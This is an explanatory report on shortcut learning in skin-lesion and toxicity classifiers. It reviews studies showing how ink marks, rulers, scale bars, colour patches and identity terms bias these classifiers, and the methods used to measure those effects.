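# Wrong cues in skin-cancer and toxicity classifiers: artefacts, identity terms and learned shortcuts

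## What is a learned shortcut?

Neural networks can learn to tell skin cancer from harmless moles from thousands of photographs that doctors have already diagnosed. In the late 2010s, researchers found that some of these networks based their output partly on things in the picture other than skin. Ink marks that a doctor had drawn beside a mole raised a network's estimate of the chance that the mole was a melanoma, a dangerous cancer of the pigment cells. Rulers and coloured patches in the picture could also shift the output.

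In the same years, websites began to use neural networks to detect abusive comments. Some gave high abuse scores to harmless sentences that named a group, such as gay or Muslim people. A comment that simply stated the writer's own identity could be flagged along with insults.

In both cases the network learned a real pattern in its training examples, so it could do well on a standard test. Researchers call this shortcut learning.

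### From labelled examples to a decision

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, such as melanoma and benign, or toxic and harmless. Developers collect examples, attach the right answer (the label) to each, and use a training procedure to find a rule that reproduces the labels, rather than writing the rule themselves. Goyal and Yap (2019) explain on the dermatology website DermNet that the label for a skin lesion is a diagnosis from either an expert dermatologist or histopathology, the study of tissue under a microscope.

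No laboratory test can settle whether a comment is toxic, so the labels come from people who read and rate the comments. In *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) give the definition used by Jigsaw, a unit of Google: a toxic comment is one so rude, disrespectful or unreasonable that it would drive someone out of the discussion. They acknowledge that classifying toxicity is subjective.

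In training, the network produces an output for an image or comment, a loss function measures how far the output is from the label, and an optimiser adjusts the network's internal numbers to shrink that gap. Many thousands of these steps produce the finished classifier. Nothing in the procedure defines a mole or an insult, so the network can learn to use any property of the input that helps to shrink the gap, including ink in an image.

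A classifier usually outputs a score between 0 and 1. Whoever runs it picks a threshold, say 0.5, and treats every score above it as a positive, so the clinic calls the patient back or the website hides the comment. A lower threshold catches more melanomas but also alarms more healthy patients. Borkan and colleagues warn that the choice of threshold can drastically change a measurement of bias, and note that some users need no threshold because they only want to rank items.

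### When a correlation counts as spurious

In statistics, a correlation between two things is spurious when neither causes the other and the link comes from coincidence or from a third factor behind both. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, give the example of tides and moonlight. Tidal range and the brightness of the night vary together because both depend on the phase of the moon. Changing the tide would not brighten the night, but someone could still predict the tide fairly well from the light.

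A non-causal link can be useful, and most machine-learning researchers judge spuriousness by more practical tests than causation. Of the 287 papers that Bell and Wang examined, only 12 defined spuriousness by causation. The most common criterion, used in 44% of the papers, was whether the correlation carries over to new data. Other criteria were whether the feature is relevant to the task (36%), whether using it does harm (28%) and whether a human would use it (18%). A paper could fall under more than one criterion.

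A spurious correlation is a statistical link between a feature and a label that holds in the training data but may not hold where the classifier is used. A shortcut is a decision rule that does well on data like the training data but fails when the spurious correlation behind it changes. Neither is a settled formal definition, and *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) still lists the lack of one as a gap in the field.

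The definition fits ink markings better than identity terms. Ink stops working as a cue at a clinic that uses pen markings differently. But if comments naming gay people were abusive more often than average on every website, the correlation would carry over to any new site, and a classifier that penalised the word "gay" would still silence gay people who write about their lives. Using identity terms as a cue can therefore cause harm even when the correlation holds.

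### Stars and moons

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) give a simple example of a learned shortcut in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a three-layer network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, every star was at the top right or bottom left, and every moon was at the top left or bottom right. The network easily classified new pictures that followed this pattern. It did no better than chance when the researchers broke the link between shape and position, because it had learned to use the objects' position instead of their shape.

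At least three rules fit the training pictures: classify by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller than the stars. All three also give the right answer on any test picture from the same source, because it has the same coincidences, so a perfect score doesn't show which rule the classifier learned. Only a test that breaks a coincidence can distinguish the rules. Moving the objects shows whether the classifier relies on position, and varying their size shows whether it counts white pixels.

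A learned shortcut differs from overfitting, in which a network fits quirks of its training examples and then fails on new ones. Developers guard against overfitting by testing on a random part of the data held back from training. A model that relies on a shortcut passes this test, and the shortcut may even raise its score. Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, proved for a class of regression models that learning a spurious correlation can improve performance on data from the training distribution. Developers who keep the model that scores best on held-back data may therefore be selecting for the shortcut.

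Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train a classifier and the data it is later used on. *WILDS* (2020), a set of ten datasets for testing classifiers under such shifts, distinguishes two kinds. The new data may come from a source that was absent from training, such as a new hospital, or the same kinds of cases may appear in different proportions, which is called subpopulation shift.

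A network's design also has some influence on which shortcuts it learns. A convolutional network, a common type in image recognition, applies the same small filters across the whole picture. Geirhos and colleagues note that this design would have ruled out the position shortcut. It would not rule out a shortcut based on ink, because the filters can detect ink anywhere in the picture.

### Where the errors gather

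Sorting the cases by true label and by whether the cue is present shows where a shortcut causes errors. The cue might be ink in skin images, and in comments it is an identity term, a word that names a demographic group.

| | Cue present (ink; a group named) | Cue absent (no ink; no group named) |
|---|---|---|
| **Melanoma; toxic comment** | Cue and label agree: mostly right | Cue and label disagree: missed melanomas, missed abuse |
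| **Benign lesion; harmless comment** | Cue and label disagree: false alarms | Cue and label agree: mostly right |

*Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) gives a formal definition using the same grid of labels and attributes. Each example has a label *y* and an attribute *a*, which together define its group, *g* = (*y*, *a*). Ordinary training minimises the average error over all examples and ignores *a*. If *a* is strongly correlated with one label and is easier to learn than the intended feature, the network will favour it, and the errors will fall on examples that pair *a* with the other label. Researchers therefore report worst-group error, the highest error in any single group, alongside the average.

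An example with ten invented skin images shows how the usual measures behave. Suppose a classifier scores the lesion itself, then adds 0.5 if the image contains ink.

| | Ink | No ink |
|---|---|---|
| **Melanoma** | 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80 | 0.40 |
| **Benign** | 0.60 | 0.25, 0.20, 0.15, 0.10 |

Sensitivity is the share of melanomas that the classifier catches. At a threshold of 0.5, it catches four of five, or 80%. Specificity is the share of benign lesions that it clears, which is also 80% at this threshold. The false positive rate is the share of benign lesions that it wrongly flags, which is one minus specificity, or 20%. The AUC (area under the curve) does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen melanoma scores higher than a randomly chosen benign lesion. With five melanomas and five benign lesions, the melanoma scores higher in 24 of the 25 possible pairs,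 so the AUC is 0.96.

The classifier is right on every image where ink and diagnosis agree and wrong on both images where they disagree, so its worst-group accuracy is zero even though those figures are respectable.

If the classifier is moved to a clinic where doctors mark every lesion before photographing it, each score that lacked the ink bonus rises by 0.5. All five melanomas and all five benign lesions now pass the threshold, so specificity falls from 80% to zero. But the AUC rises to 1.0, because with ink on every image, only the lesion affects the ranking. *WILDS* prefers not to rely on an AUC within each group for a related reason, arguing that it assumes a separate threshold for every group.

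Borkan and colleagues still use the AUC, but compute it across groups. One of their measures compares harmless comments that name a group with toxic comments that do not, the two cases where the cue and the label disagree. The same comparison on the ten images gives an AUC of 0, because the inked benign lesion scores 0.60 and the unmarked melanoma scores 0.40.

The pattern is less clean in real classifiers. *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (2023) took skin images from the public archive of the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC). About half of the benign lesions in these images have a coloured patch beside them, so a patch suggests "benign". A standard network did worst on the benign lesions without a patch, as expected from the grid.

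A learned shortcut explains the results for comments less neatly. *WILDS* used some 450,000 comments and measured sensitivity and specificity separately for those that mention each of eight groups. A standard network reached 92.2% accuracy on average and 56.0% in its worst group. But one of the groups it did poorly on, at 57.4%, was toxic comments that mention religions other than Christianity and Islam, where an association between identity terms and toxicity should have helped. Toxic comments were a minority of the data, and the network did worse on them in general.

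The false alarms are easier to see in a version of the classifier trained with the two labels balanced. It correctly labelled 92.6% of the harmless comments that mention Christians, compared with 76.0% for LGBTQ people and 72.2% for Black people. The cue may not explain the whole gap, because raters may disagree more often over comments about some groups than about others.

Accuracy alone would make shortcuts hard to identify, because it also depends on how common positive cases are. *meval* (2025), which presents a toolbox for comparing subgroups, tested a classifier on ISIC images and found significant differences in accuracy between subgroups. These differences seemed to reflect mainly how common malignant lesions were in each subgroup, and the AUCs did not differ significantly.

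### Present in the network, or used by it?

A network turns an input into a score by computing long lists of numbers, called its internal representation. Researchers can train a simpler classifier, called a probe, to read a property from those numbers, such as whether an image contains ink or a comment names a group. If the probe succeeds, the information is present in the representation, but it may not affect the score. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) made this point about language models and proposed a direct test of whether a property matters, by deleting it from the representation and checking whether the output changes. The model did not necessarily use the properties that a probe could read with high accuracy.

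Removing any information may hurt performance, so the test needs a control. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) sets out the full sequence. The researcher checks that the property is present, removes it, compares the drop in performance with the drop after removing the same amount of random information, and then restores the property to see whether performance recovers.

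*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a companion method, activation patching, in which the researcher copies part of the representation of one input into the processing of another. With a skin classifier, the researcher could take the part that represents the ink in a marked image and insert it while the network processes an unmarked one. A rise in the melanoma score would show that the network uses the ink.

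The difference between learning information and using it matters in medicine, where networks may learn a good deal that they don't use. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) cites clinical work in which models often encoded a patient's age or sex, though this did not always lead to unfair predictions.

It is also unclear how much of the intended feature a network retains when it relies on a shortcut. Some repair methods assume that the network has learned both features but relies on the wrong one. According to *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026), this assumption lacks theoretical justification. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) compared image networks after training on skewed and on clean data, and found that the early layers contributed to the shortcut mostly by encoding the spurious feature, and the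 deep layers mostly by losing the intended one. If that loss is severe, a skin classifier that relies on ink would have little other information to use once the ink is removed.

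## How did ink marks and rulers come to count as signs of melanoma?

Clinicians add ink marks and rulers to skin photographs mostly when a lesion worries them. Before a biopsy, a dermatologist often marks the suspicious spot with gentian violet, a purple surgical dye. Dermatologists may also hold a ruler against a possible tumour to record its size. An unremarkable mole is less likely to get either. Ink and rulers are artefacts, meaning anything in a skin image other than the patient's skin or lesion. Dermatologists' suspicions are right often enough that these two artefacts are more common beside cancers.

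How lesions get their labels can strengthen the link between ink and melanoma. In *Robustness of a neural network approved for skin cancer diagnosis*, Zimmermann, Winkler and colleagues describe a set of 385 lesions in which a laboratory confirmed every malignant diagnosis. Experts diagnosed about two thirds of the benign lesions by consensus and at least a year of follow-up, without a tissue sample. Only lesions that will be sent to a laboratory need a surgical mark. In a training set labelled this way, most of the ink would be on biopsied lesions, which would include all of the cancers.

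A network that uses ink marks therefore relies partly on a dermatologist's judgement. This works as long as the pictures come from clinics where someone has already assessed the lesion and marked it accordingly.

### The ruler at Stanford

The best-known example involves a classifier from Stanford University. In *Dermatologist-level classification of skin cancer with deep neural networks*, Esteva, Kuprel and colleagues (2017) presented a convolutional network that they had trained on about 129,000 images to recognise skin cancer. That year, Roberto Novoa, a dermatologist in the Stanford group, told the American news site The Daily Beast that the algorithm had performed as well as board-certified dermatologists on a separate set of biopsy images with known diagnoses.

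Novoa also said that the algorithm was more likely to classify a lesion as malignant if the image contained a ruler. Dermatologists tend to measure only the lesions that concern them, so a ruler in the group's biopsy images was associated with a higher chance of cancer. He gave no figures for how many images had rulers or how much a ruler changed the output.

Researchers who repeat the story usually cite *Automated Classification of Skin Lesions* (Narla, Kuprel and colleagues, 2018), a short reply to two letters about automated diagnosis. Three of its five authors had worked on the 2017 classifier. Its abstract mentions "possible pitfalls" in general terms but includes no number for rulers. The Stanford group appears never to have published a measurement of the effect.

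Later versions of the story are much stronger. Altmetric, a service that collects online mentions of research papers, lists a post in which the cardiologist Eric Topol calls the ruler in the 2017 paper the "classic medical neural net fake out". *AI and the ruler*, a post on the blog Weird Universe, quotes an account in which saliency methods, which highlight the parts of an image that most affected an output, showed that the ruler was "the single most influential thing" the model looked for. The blogger traced the story to an October 2018 article, which fits the date of the Stanford letter.

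Novoa's account is evidence that the network tended to treat rulers as a sign of cancer, but it doesn't show that the published classifier relied on little else. He did not mention saliency methods or rank the ruler against the other features the network used. A network that responded almost only to rulers would also have missed cancers photographed without one.

The classifier's good test result doesn't rule out that it relied on rulers, though. The test images were also biopsy images, and if rulers appeared more often with cancer there too, the shortcut would have raised the score, just as position did for the network that sorted stars from moons. To find out how much of the result came from rulers, someone would have to cover them up and rerun the test.

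The ruler story comes from a member of the team that built the classifier, which gives it more support than some cautionary tales about machine learning. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* examines an older one, in which a network supposedly learned to recognise the time of day instead of tanks, and concludes that it probably never happened.

### Gentian violet on 130 lesions

To measure an artefact's effect, a researcher needs two images of the same lesion, one with the artefact and one without. A counterfactual edit changes one feature of an input and keeps the rest fixed. Julia Winkler and colleagues in Heidelberg made such edits with ink and reported them in *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019).

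The researchers tested a convolutional network that was already approved as a medical device in Europe. It had been trained on more than 120,000 dermoscopic images, which are magnified, specially lit photographs of skin lesions. The test set held 130 lesions: 23 melanomas and 107 naevi, or benign moles. Each lesion appeared in three versions: unmarked, marked with gentian violet ink, and cropped by hand to remove the ink.

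The team photographed each naevus with and without real ink markings on the skin. For the melanomas, they added digital ink to the images. They compared the two kinds of ink on 20 naevi to check that digital ink was a fair substitute.

| Version of the image | Melanomas caught (of 23) | Naevi cleared (of 107) | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked | 22 (95.7%) | 90 (84.1%) | 0.969 |
| Marked | 23 (100%) | 49 (45.8%) | 0.922 |
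| Cropped | 23 (100%) | 104 (97.2%) | 0.993 |

With ink on the skin, false alarms among the same 107 moles rose from 17 to 58, and the moles' mean melanoma score rose from 0.16 to 0.54. The scores of some marked moles did not change.

The fall in specificity is the best supported of these results. It was measured entirely with real ink, and the 95% confidence intervals are far apart, at 76.0% to 89.8% for unmarked naevi and 36.7% to 55.2% for marked ones. The evidence on melanomas is weaker because the gain in sensitivity comes from a single melanoma, which was marked with digital ink. The check on 20 naevi could not show that digital and real ink have the same effect on a melanoma.

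With ink, the AUC fell from 0.969 to 0.922. It would have stayed the same if ink had raised every score by the same amount, so the drop suggests that ink moved some naevi above some melanomas. Part of the drop could also come from the difference between real ink on one group and digital ink on the other. Either way, the ranking stayed mostly intact. A higher threshold for marked images would have corrected many of the false positives caused by ink, but only if someone knew which images were marked.

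The network classified 104 naevi as benign in the cropped images, 14 more than in the unmarked images, which had no ink. Something besides ink must therefore have been raising the scores in the uncropped images. It may have been the surrounding skin or the size of the lesion in the frame, since a cropped lesion fills more of the image. Comparing marked with unmarked images therefore gives a better estimate of the ink's effect than comparing marked with cropped images, which overstates it.

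The Heidelberg researchers suggested that markings were more common on the melanomas in the training images and that the network had learned the association. This is an inference, as their wording makes clear. They did not report a count of markings in the training set or train a second network on images without ink to see whether the effect went away. Their heat maps, a type of saliency map, linked the false alarms to the blue markings. Such maps have problems of their own, and even a reliable one would show only where the network responded, not how it learned to do so.

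The same false alarms could arise without any marked melanomas in the training data. Some melanomas have blue or blue-grey areas, so a network might learn from the lesions themselves to associate blue with melanoma and then react to blue dye. Marked training images are still the more natural explanation, given how clinicians work, but the 2019 experiment can't separate the two.

### Scale bars and dark corners

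The Heidelberg group then studied scale bars, the small printed or digital rulers that show a lesion's size in an image, which are much closer to the Stanford ruler. In *Association between different scale bars in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance*, Winkler, Sies and colleagues (2021) digitally added scale bars to images of the same 130 lesions, using six designs from different manufacturers. With a control version that had no bar, this made seven versions of each lesion, or 910 images in all. The network was Moleanalyzer-pro, made by the German firm FotoFinder and by then trained on more than 150,000 images.

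Without a scale bar, the network detected 87.0% of the melanomas and correctly classified 87.9% of the naevi as benign, with an AUC of 0.953. None of the six scale-bar designs changed sensitivity significantly, but four reduced specificity to between 0% and 43.9%. At 0% specificity, the network classified all 107 naevi as malignant because of a bar at the side of the picture.

Two of the designs also reduced the AUC significantly, one to 0.848 and the other to 0.520, barely better than chance. A clinic could not fix the second case by moving the threshold, because the scores no longer ranked melanomas above naevi. Four designs cut specificity but only two significantly cut the AUC, so at least two left the ranking more or less intact while pushing many naevi over the threshold.

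The most useful finding for anyone who wants to predict these failures is that the network responded differently to different designs of ruler, which a person would put in a single category. A developer who had tested only one of the two designs that did not significantly reduce specificity could have concluded that the product ignored scale bars. Winkler and colleagues recommended keeping scale bars out of images meant for such a network unless its makers have taken specific measures against the effect.

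The study also provides a measured case of a ruler-like object pushing a skin classifier towards "malignant", which the ruler story had lacked. It used a different network and a different type of image, so it makes Novoa's observation more plausible but doesn't measure the effect in the Stanford network.

The tube of a dermatoscope, the magnifying instrument used to take dermoscopic images, can leave a dark border around the picture, an accidental artefact known as dark corners. In a separate test of Moleanalyzer-pro, published in 2021, researchers took images of 60 malignant and 173 benign lesions without this border. They made three edited copies of each image, with a small, medium or large border, which gave 932 images including the originals. Moleanalyzer-pro classifies a lesion as malignant if its score is above 0.5.

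Small and medium borders made little difference. With large borders, specificity fell from 96.5% to 87.9%, raising the number of false alarms among the benign lesions from 6 to 21. Sensitivity rose from 90.0% to 96.7%, but with 60 malignant lesions this change was too small to be statistically significant. The AUC barely changed, from 0.961 to 0.962. This is close to a pure shift, in which the scores rise but the order of the lesions stays the same. A higher threshold for images with large borders would correct most of it.

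Clinicians' suspicion explains ink marks more easily than dark corners. Dark corners depend on the instrument and its zoom setting, and perhaps on the clinic. They could have become associated with melanoma if, say, a hospital that treats many melanomas used a device that produces them, but the experiment tested only how the finished product responded.

### Purple dots and large multimodal models

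The networks in these tests learned from labelled skin images and only classify such images. Large multimodal models, by contrast, take text and images together and produce text, and their developers train them mostly on general material from the internet. A user can show one a photograph and ask whether the lesion is benign or malignant, without first training it on thousands of diagnosed moles. It was therefore unclear whether ink would affect such a model's answer at all.

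Janizek, Lateef and colleagues (2026), in *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*, found that at least one such model does use shortcuts. They were following up an odd result from a 2025 study that three of the four researchers had worked on. In that study, adding a few diagnosed examples to the prompt made GPT-4o, a commercial model, better at classifying lesions on dark skin and worse on light skin. To investigate, Janizek and colleagues needed access to a model's internal numbers, which is not available for commercial models, so they studied a small open model, OpenFlamingo-3B-Instruct, in which they had found a similar pattern.

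Their method, visual concept ranking, starts with a set of images and a long list of words, such as the 20,000 most common in English plus dermatology terms. It then follows four steps.

1. A second model, which has learned to match pictures with captions, scores how well each word fits each image.
2. The researchers record the internal activations of the model under study as it processes each image. For every word, they fit a linear regression that predicts the word's scores from the activations. The fitted weights define a direction in the space of activations that stands for the concept.
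3. They calculate how much the log-probability of the answer "malignant" would change if the activations moved slightly in that direction, and average the result over all the images.
4. They repeat the procedure on resampled sets of images and keep only the concepts whose effect is reliably different from zero. With 20,000 words, many would pass an ordinary significance test by luck, so they divide the usual cut-off of 0.05 by the number of words.

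The importance of concept *k* is ψₖ = (1/*N*) Σᵢ ∇*S*(*a*ᵢ) · *v*ₖ. Here *a*ᵢ stands for the activations on image *i*, *S* is the log-probability of "malignant", *v*ₖ is the direction for the concept and *N* is the number of images. The regression alone would be only a probe, so the gradient ∇*S* is needed to test whether the concept affects the answer.

Janizek and colleagues first tried the method on drawings of simple shapes, using models they had trained themselves, where they could measure each feature's effect. The method's scores tracked the measured effects well for six of eight pairs of features, such as red and green or square and circle, but failed for the two pairs that concerned position in the image. In a harder test, a feature that had appeared with one label in training appeared with the opposite label in the images used for the analysis. The method got the direction of that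 feature's effect right 92% of the time, compared with 18% for a simpler method that only correlates concepts with outputs.

On skin images, two of the concepts that pushed OpenFlamingo towards "malignant" were "tattoo" and "purpura/petechiae" (small bleeds under the skin), although neither is an obvious sign of skin cancer. The images that matched these concepts most strongly showed blue and purple ink from surgical markings, for which the captioning model had no closer term. At least one of the two concepts was significant for dark skin both with and without examples in the prompt, but for light skin only without examples.

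This gave the researchers a prediction they could test by editing pictures. They used Google's Gemini 3 to generate close-ups of light and dark skin without lesions. They then added four purple dots to each picture at random places, using exactly the same colour for both skin tones. They measured how the dots changed the log-probability of "malignant", once with no diagnosed examples in the prompt and once with 16 (4 malignant and 12 benign).

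| | No examples in the prompt | 16 diagnosed examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| **Light skin** | Dots raised the probability of "malignant" | No such effect |
| **Dark skin** | Dots raised the probability of "malignant" | Dots raised the probability of "malignant" |

The result matched the prediction in all four cases. Visibility is unlikely to explain the difference between skin tones, because the effect was more persistent on dark skin, where dark purple stands out less. Janizek and colleagues suggest that the prompt examples may have contained different amounts of ink on light and dark skin. They balanced the examples by skin tone but don't report balancing them by ink, so this remains a guess.

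The older networks' reliance on ink was fixed once they were trained, but OpenFlamingo's changed with the wording around the image, even though its parameters stayed the same. The results of auditing such a model with one prompt may therefore not hold for another.

The pictures in the experiment contained no lesion, so the model had to judge something that wasn't there. A change in log-probability also need not change the answer that a user sees. OpenFlamingo is a small research model, far weaker than the commercial models of 2026, and is not a medical product. Similar behaviour in GPT-4o prompted the study, but the researchers did not test GPT-4o with purple dots.

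The same method also found cues other than ink. A slightly larger version of the model, OpenFlamingo-4B, gave lower probabilities of malignancy when the researchers placed patches of skin on a face or scalp. Janizek and colleagues warn that such a model could miss cancers there. On chest X-rays, one of the top concepts for telling normal from abnormal images was "wiring", which matched pacemaker wires and heart-monitor leads. A monitor lead, like ink on a mole, is a sign that a doctor was already worried about the patient.

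### From test images to patients

Each of these experiments changed the image but not the lesion's true diagnosis, so they are good evidence that the artefact caused the change in the classifier's output. They are much weaker evidence about how many patients get a wrong result.

We lack a figure for how often ink marks appear in the images that clinics submit. The Heidelberg researchers marked every lesion, and specificity fell from 84.1% to 45.8%. If clinicians marked only one naevus in ten, and the marked ones were otherwise like the rest, specificity would fall only to about 80%. In practice, clinicians would mark the odd-looking naevi, which probably have higher scores even without ink and so need a smaller increase to cross the threshold.

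The proportion of flagged lesions that are melanomas also depends on how common melanoma is among the lesions tested. Melanomas made up 18% of the Heidelberg test set. More than half of the lesions that the network flagged in the unmarked images were melanomas, compared with 28% when every lesion was marked with ink. If only 1% of lesions were melanomas, the same sensitivity and specificity would mean that about 6% of flagged lesions were melanomas without ink, and about 2% with it.

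Some variation in the classifier's output is normal even without artefacts. In a 2026 poster on Moleanalyzer-pro, Zimmermann and colleagues measured this variation by photographing 385 lesions repeatedly under standardised conditions, rotating the camera and changing the zoom, to collect 2,744 images. Between images of the same lesion, the score moved by 0.10 on average and the predicted class changed in 7.5% of cases. In the 2019 experiment, ink raised the mean score of 107 moles by 0.38 and added 41 false alarms. The two studies used different lesions and may have used different versions of the software, but ordinary variation between photographs is far too small to explain the effect of ink.

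The harm from a false alarm also depends on how the doctor responds. A dermatologist who has inked a mole for biopsy will probably remove it whatever the software reports, so a false alarm may change nothing for that patient. An undecided doctor could mistake a high score for an independent second opinion when the doctor's own ink mark may have raised it, and so count the same suspicion twice. None of these studies observed doctors using the scores, so how often this happens is unknown.

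The risk of missed cancers is even harder to judge from this evidence. A network that has learned to associate ink with melanoma might score unmarked melanomas too low. In the 2019 test, the network missed one of 23 unmarked melanomas, but with so few cases the confidence interval for sensitivity runs from 79% to 99.2%, so the problem could be anywhere from negligible to serious. Ink, scale bars and large dark borders all raised scores, which makes false alarms more likely. The coloured patches beside many benign lesions in the ISIC archive could lower scores and so lead to missed cancers.

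## How much do artefacts distort results on public skin-image collections?

Much research on skin-cancer classifiers relies on a few public image collections for both training and testing. *Analysis of the ISIC image datasets* (Cassidy, Kendrick and colleagues, 2021) describes the ISIC datasets as a leading repository for the field. If an artefact accompanies one diagnosis throughout a collection, a classifier that uses the artefact as a shortcut gets a higher published score. Researchers have tried to measure this effect by painting artefacts out of images, pasting them in, and covering the lesion.

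### One archive, many clinics

The International Skin Imaging Collaboration began assembling its archive in 2016 and has since run several public challenges, in which teams compete to classify the same images. Bissoto, Fornaciali and colleagues (2019), in *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets*, counted more than 23,000 images from clinical centres in several countries. The archive has grown since then, and the 2020 challenge alone had 33,126 labelled images.

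The contributing clinics see different kinds of patients. *HAM10000*, one of the best-known ISIC datasets, combines images from an Austrian referral centre and an Australian primary-care practice. According to *The HAM10000 dataset, a large collection of multi-source dermatoscopic images* (2018), the Austrian patients were at high risk of melanoma and often had many naevi. The Australian patients typically had severe sun damage, which often shows in the skin around the lesion.

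The equipment varies as well. Pewton, Cassidy and colleagues (2023) report that ISIC images include scanned slides, video stills and pictures from dedicated dermoscopy cameras. The lenses range from 10 to 30 mm in diameter, and some are scratched or dirty. Only some photographers put fluid between the lens and the skin.

Pooling such images creates a problem if the share of melanomas also differs between sources. *Investigating the ABCDE Rule in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Bolelli, Lumetti and colleagues, 2025) reports such a difference between two ISIC challenge datasets that researchers often merge. Melanomas make up 17.8% of the 25,331 images from 2019 but 1.8% of the images from 2020. About 88% of the melanomas in the merged collection, and 39% of the other images, therefore come from the 2019 dataset.

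Suppose a program could recognise only which dataset an image came from, and gave every 2019 image the higher score. For a yes-or-no cue like this, the AUC is 0.5 plus half the difference between the two shares, so the program would reach about 0.75 without using any information about the lesion. Real networks may not do this, but Bolelli and colleagues cite earlier research in which networks could recognise the model of the imaging device and its settings.

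Unlike ink, which reflects a doctor's suspicion, a coloured patch may simply show which clinic or study supplied the picture.

### Where did the coloured patches come from?

Researchers describe the patches differently. *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models* (Nauta, Walsh and colleagues, 2021) calls them colour calibration charts, which photographers use to correct the colours in a picture. *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?* (Bissoto, Valle and Avila, 2020) describes them as patches applied to the patient's skin. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) lists "blue coloured band-aid or patch" among the spurious features of ISIC images.

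One account traces the patches to the Study of Nevi in Children (SONIC), a study of how moles develop. Scope explains in *Principles for Melanoma Diagnosis Learned From the Study of Nevi in Children* that moles often appear in the first two decades of life, which makes this a good period for studying them. Melanoma is very rare at that age, so the study would contribute thousands of benign images and few or no melanomas.

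The distribution of the patches fits this account. Nauta and colleagues found them in 8,973 benign images and no malignant ones. The patches don't seem to be a routine part of dermoscopy. Bissoto and colleagues found none in the Interactive Atlas of Dermoscopy, a teaching collection, and Bolelli and colleagues found none in 25,849 images from the University Hospital of Modena.

This circumstantial evidence suggests that the patches came from one or a few projects that photographed harmless moles, but it doesn't identify SONIC as the source. The archive records an approximate age for many patients, so comparing the ages of patients with and without patches in their images would be a useful test. Nauta and colleagues don't report such a comparison.

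If the account is right, a patch indicates both a particular study and a young patient. Even with the patch removed, a network could still use the child's skin and any effects of the study's camera and lighting. Unlike an arbitrary artefact, age is also related to the risk of melanoma, so a network that gave children's moles low scores would often be right at other clinics too.

### Patches painted out and pasted in

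Nauta and colleagues measured the effect of the patches directly. They split 2,506 malignant and 19,298 benign images from the ISIC archive into 80% for training and 20% for testing. Their classifier was VGG16, a standard convolutional network already trained on general photographs. They kept its feature-extraction layers fixed and trained only the final layers to separate malignant from benign lesions. They classified a lesion as malignant if its score exceeded 0.4.

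They removed patches by inpainting, in which a second network fills a blanked-out part of an image with plausible pixels. They trained this network only on images without patches, so that it would learn to fill the gap with skin. To check whether inpainting itself affected the classifier, they also inpainted random areas near the edges of patch-free images, and most of the classifier's scores hardly changed.

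The researchers then did the reverse, pasting patches from benign images into malignant ones. The test set contained 492 malignant images. They excluded those in which the pasted patch overlapped the lesion, which left 361.

| Test images | Measure | Original network | Network retrained on cleaned images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign, with the patch | Specificity | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Benign, patch painted out | Specificity | 0.788 | 0.993 |
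| Malignant, without a patch | Sensitivity | 0.886 | 0.839 |
| Malignant, patch pasted in | Sensitivity | 0.191 | 0.512 |

Painting out the patch moved the original network's score towards "malignant" in 99.7% of the benign images, by 0.268 on average. Most of these images still scored below the threshold, so the network did not rely on the patch alone to classify them as benign.

Pasting in a patch had a much larger effect. The original network detected about 320 of the 361 cancers without a patch, but only 69 when one was added. An ordinary test on the archive could not have revealed this failure, because none of its malignant lesions had a patch beside them. It would matter at a clinic that placed a colour chart beside every lesion, including melanomas.

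A pasted patch also hides some skin, which could have changed the score by itself. To check this, Nauta and colleagues filled the same areas with artificial skin instead of a patch. The scores stayed close to those of the original images, so the loss of visible skin does not explain the missed cancers.

They then painted the patches out of the training images and retrained the network. The new network barely responded when they removed patches from benign test images. But pasting patches into malignant images still cut its sensitivity from 0.839 to 0.512, even though the cleaned training images should have contained no patches.

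Nauta and colleagues suggest that the patches were unlike anything in the cleaned training data, which made the output unreliable. This could explain why the scores changed, but not why 93.4% of them moved towards "benign". Another possibility is that traces of the patches remained in the training data, because the masks used to locate them did not always cover them completely. The researchers widened the masks to fix this, but any coloured edges that remained would have appeared only in benign training images.

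Pasting patches into images lowered the original network's sensitivity by about 70 percentage points and the retrained network's by about 33. The 37-point difference is a better estimate than the full 70 points of the effect of patches in the original network's training data. Some of the remaining loss might occur in any network of this type, whatever its training images contained.

### How much do patches inflate the score?

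Images with a patch make up 46% of the benign images, and the original network classified almost all of them correctly. When Nauta and colleagues left these images out of the test, the network's specificity fell from 0.750 to 0.537. Its sensitivity stayed at 0.902 because no malignant image had a patch.

The patches themselves cannot explain the whole drop in specificity. The retrained network's specificity fell almost as far, from 0.775 to 0.586, although painting out patches hardly affected its output. The patch images must be easier to classify for some other reason.

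With the patches painted out, the original network's specificity on the benign patch images was 0.788. Combining this with 0.537 for the other benign images gives an overall specificity of about 0.65. By this rough estimate, painting out every patch would lower the network's specificity by about 10 points, and then removing those images from the test would lower it by another 11 or 12.

Nauta and colleagues think patches may appear more often beside lesions that are more clearly benign, which would make sense if most of these lesions were children's moles. A network could also recognise the patch images by their lighting or some other trace of their source. The results do not distinguish between these explanations.

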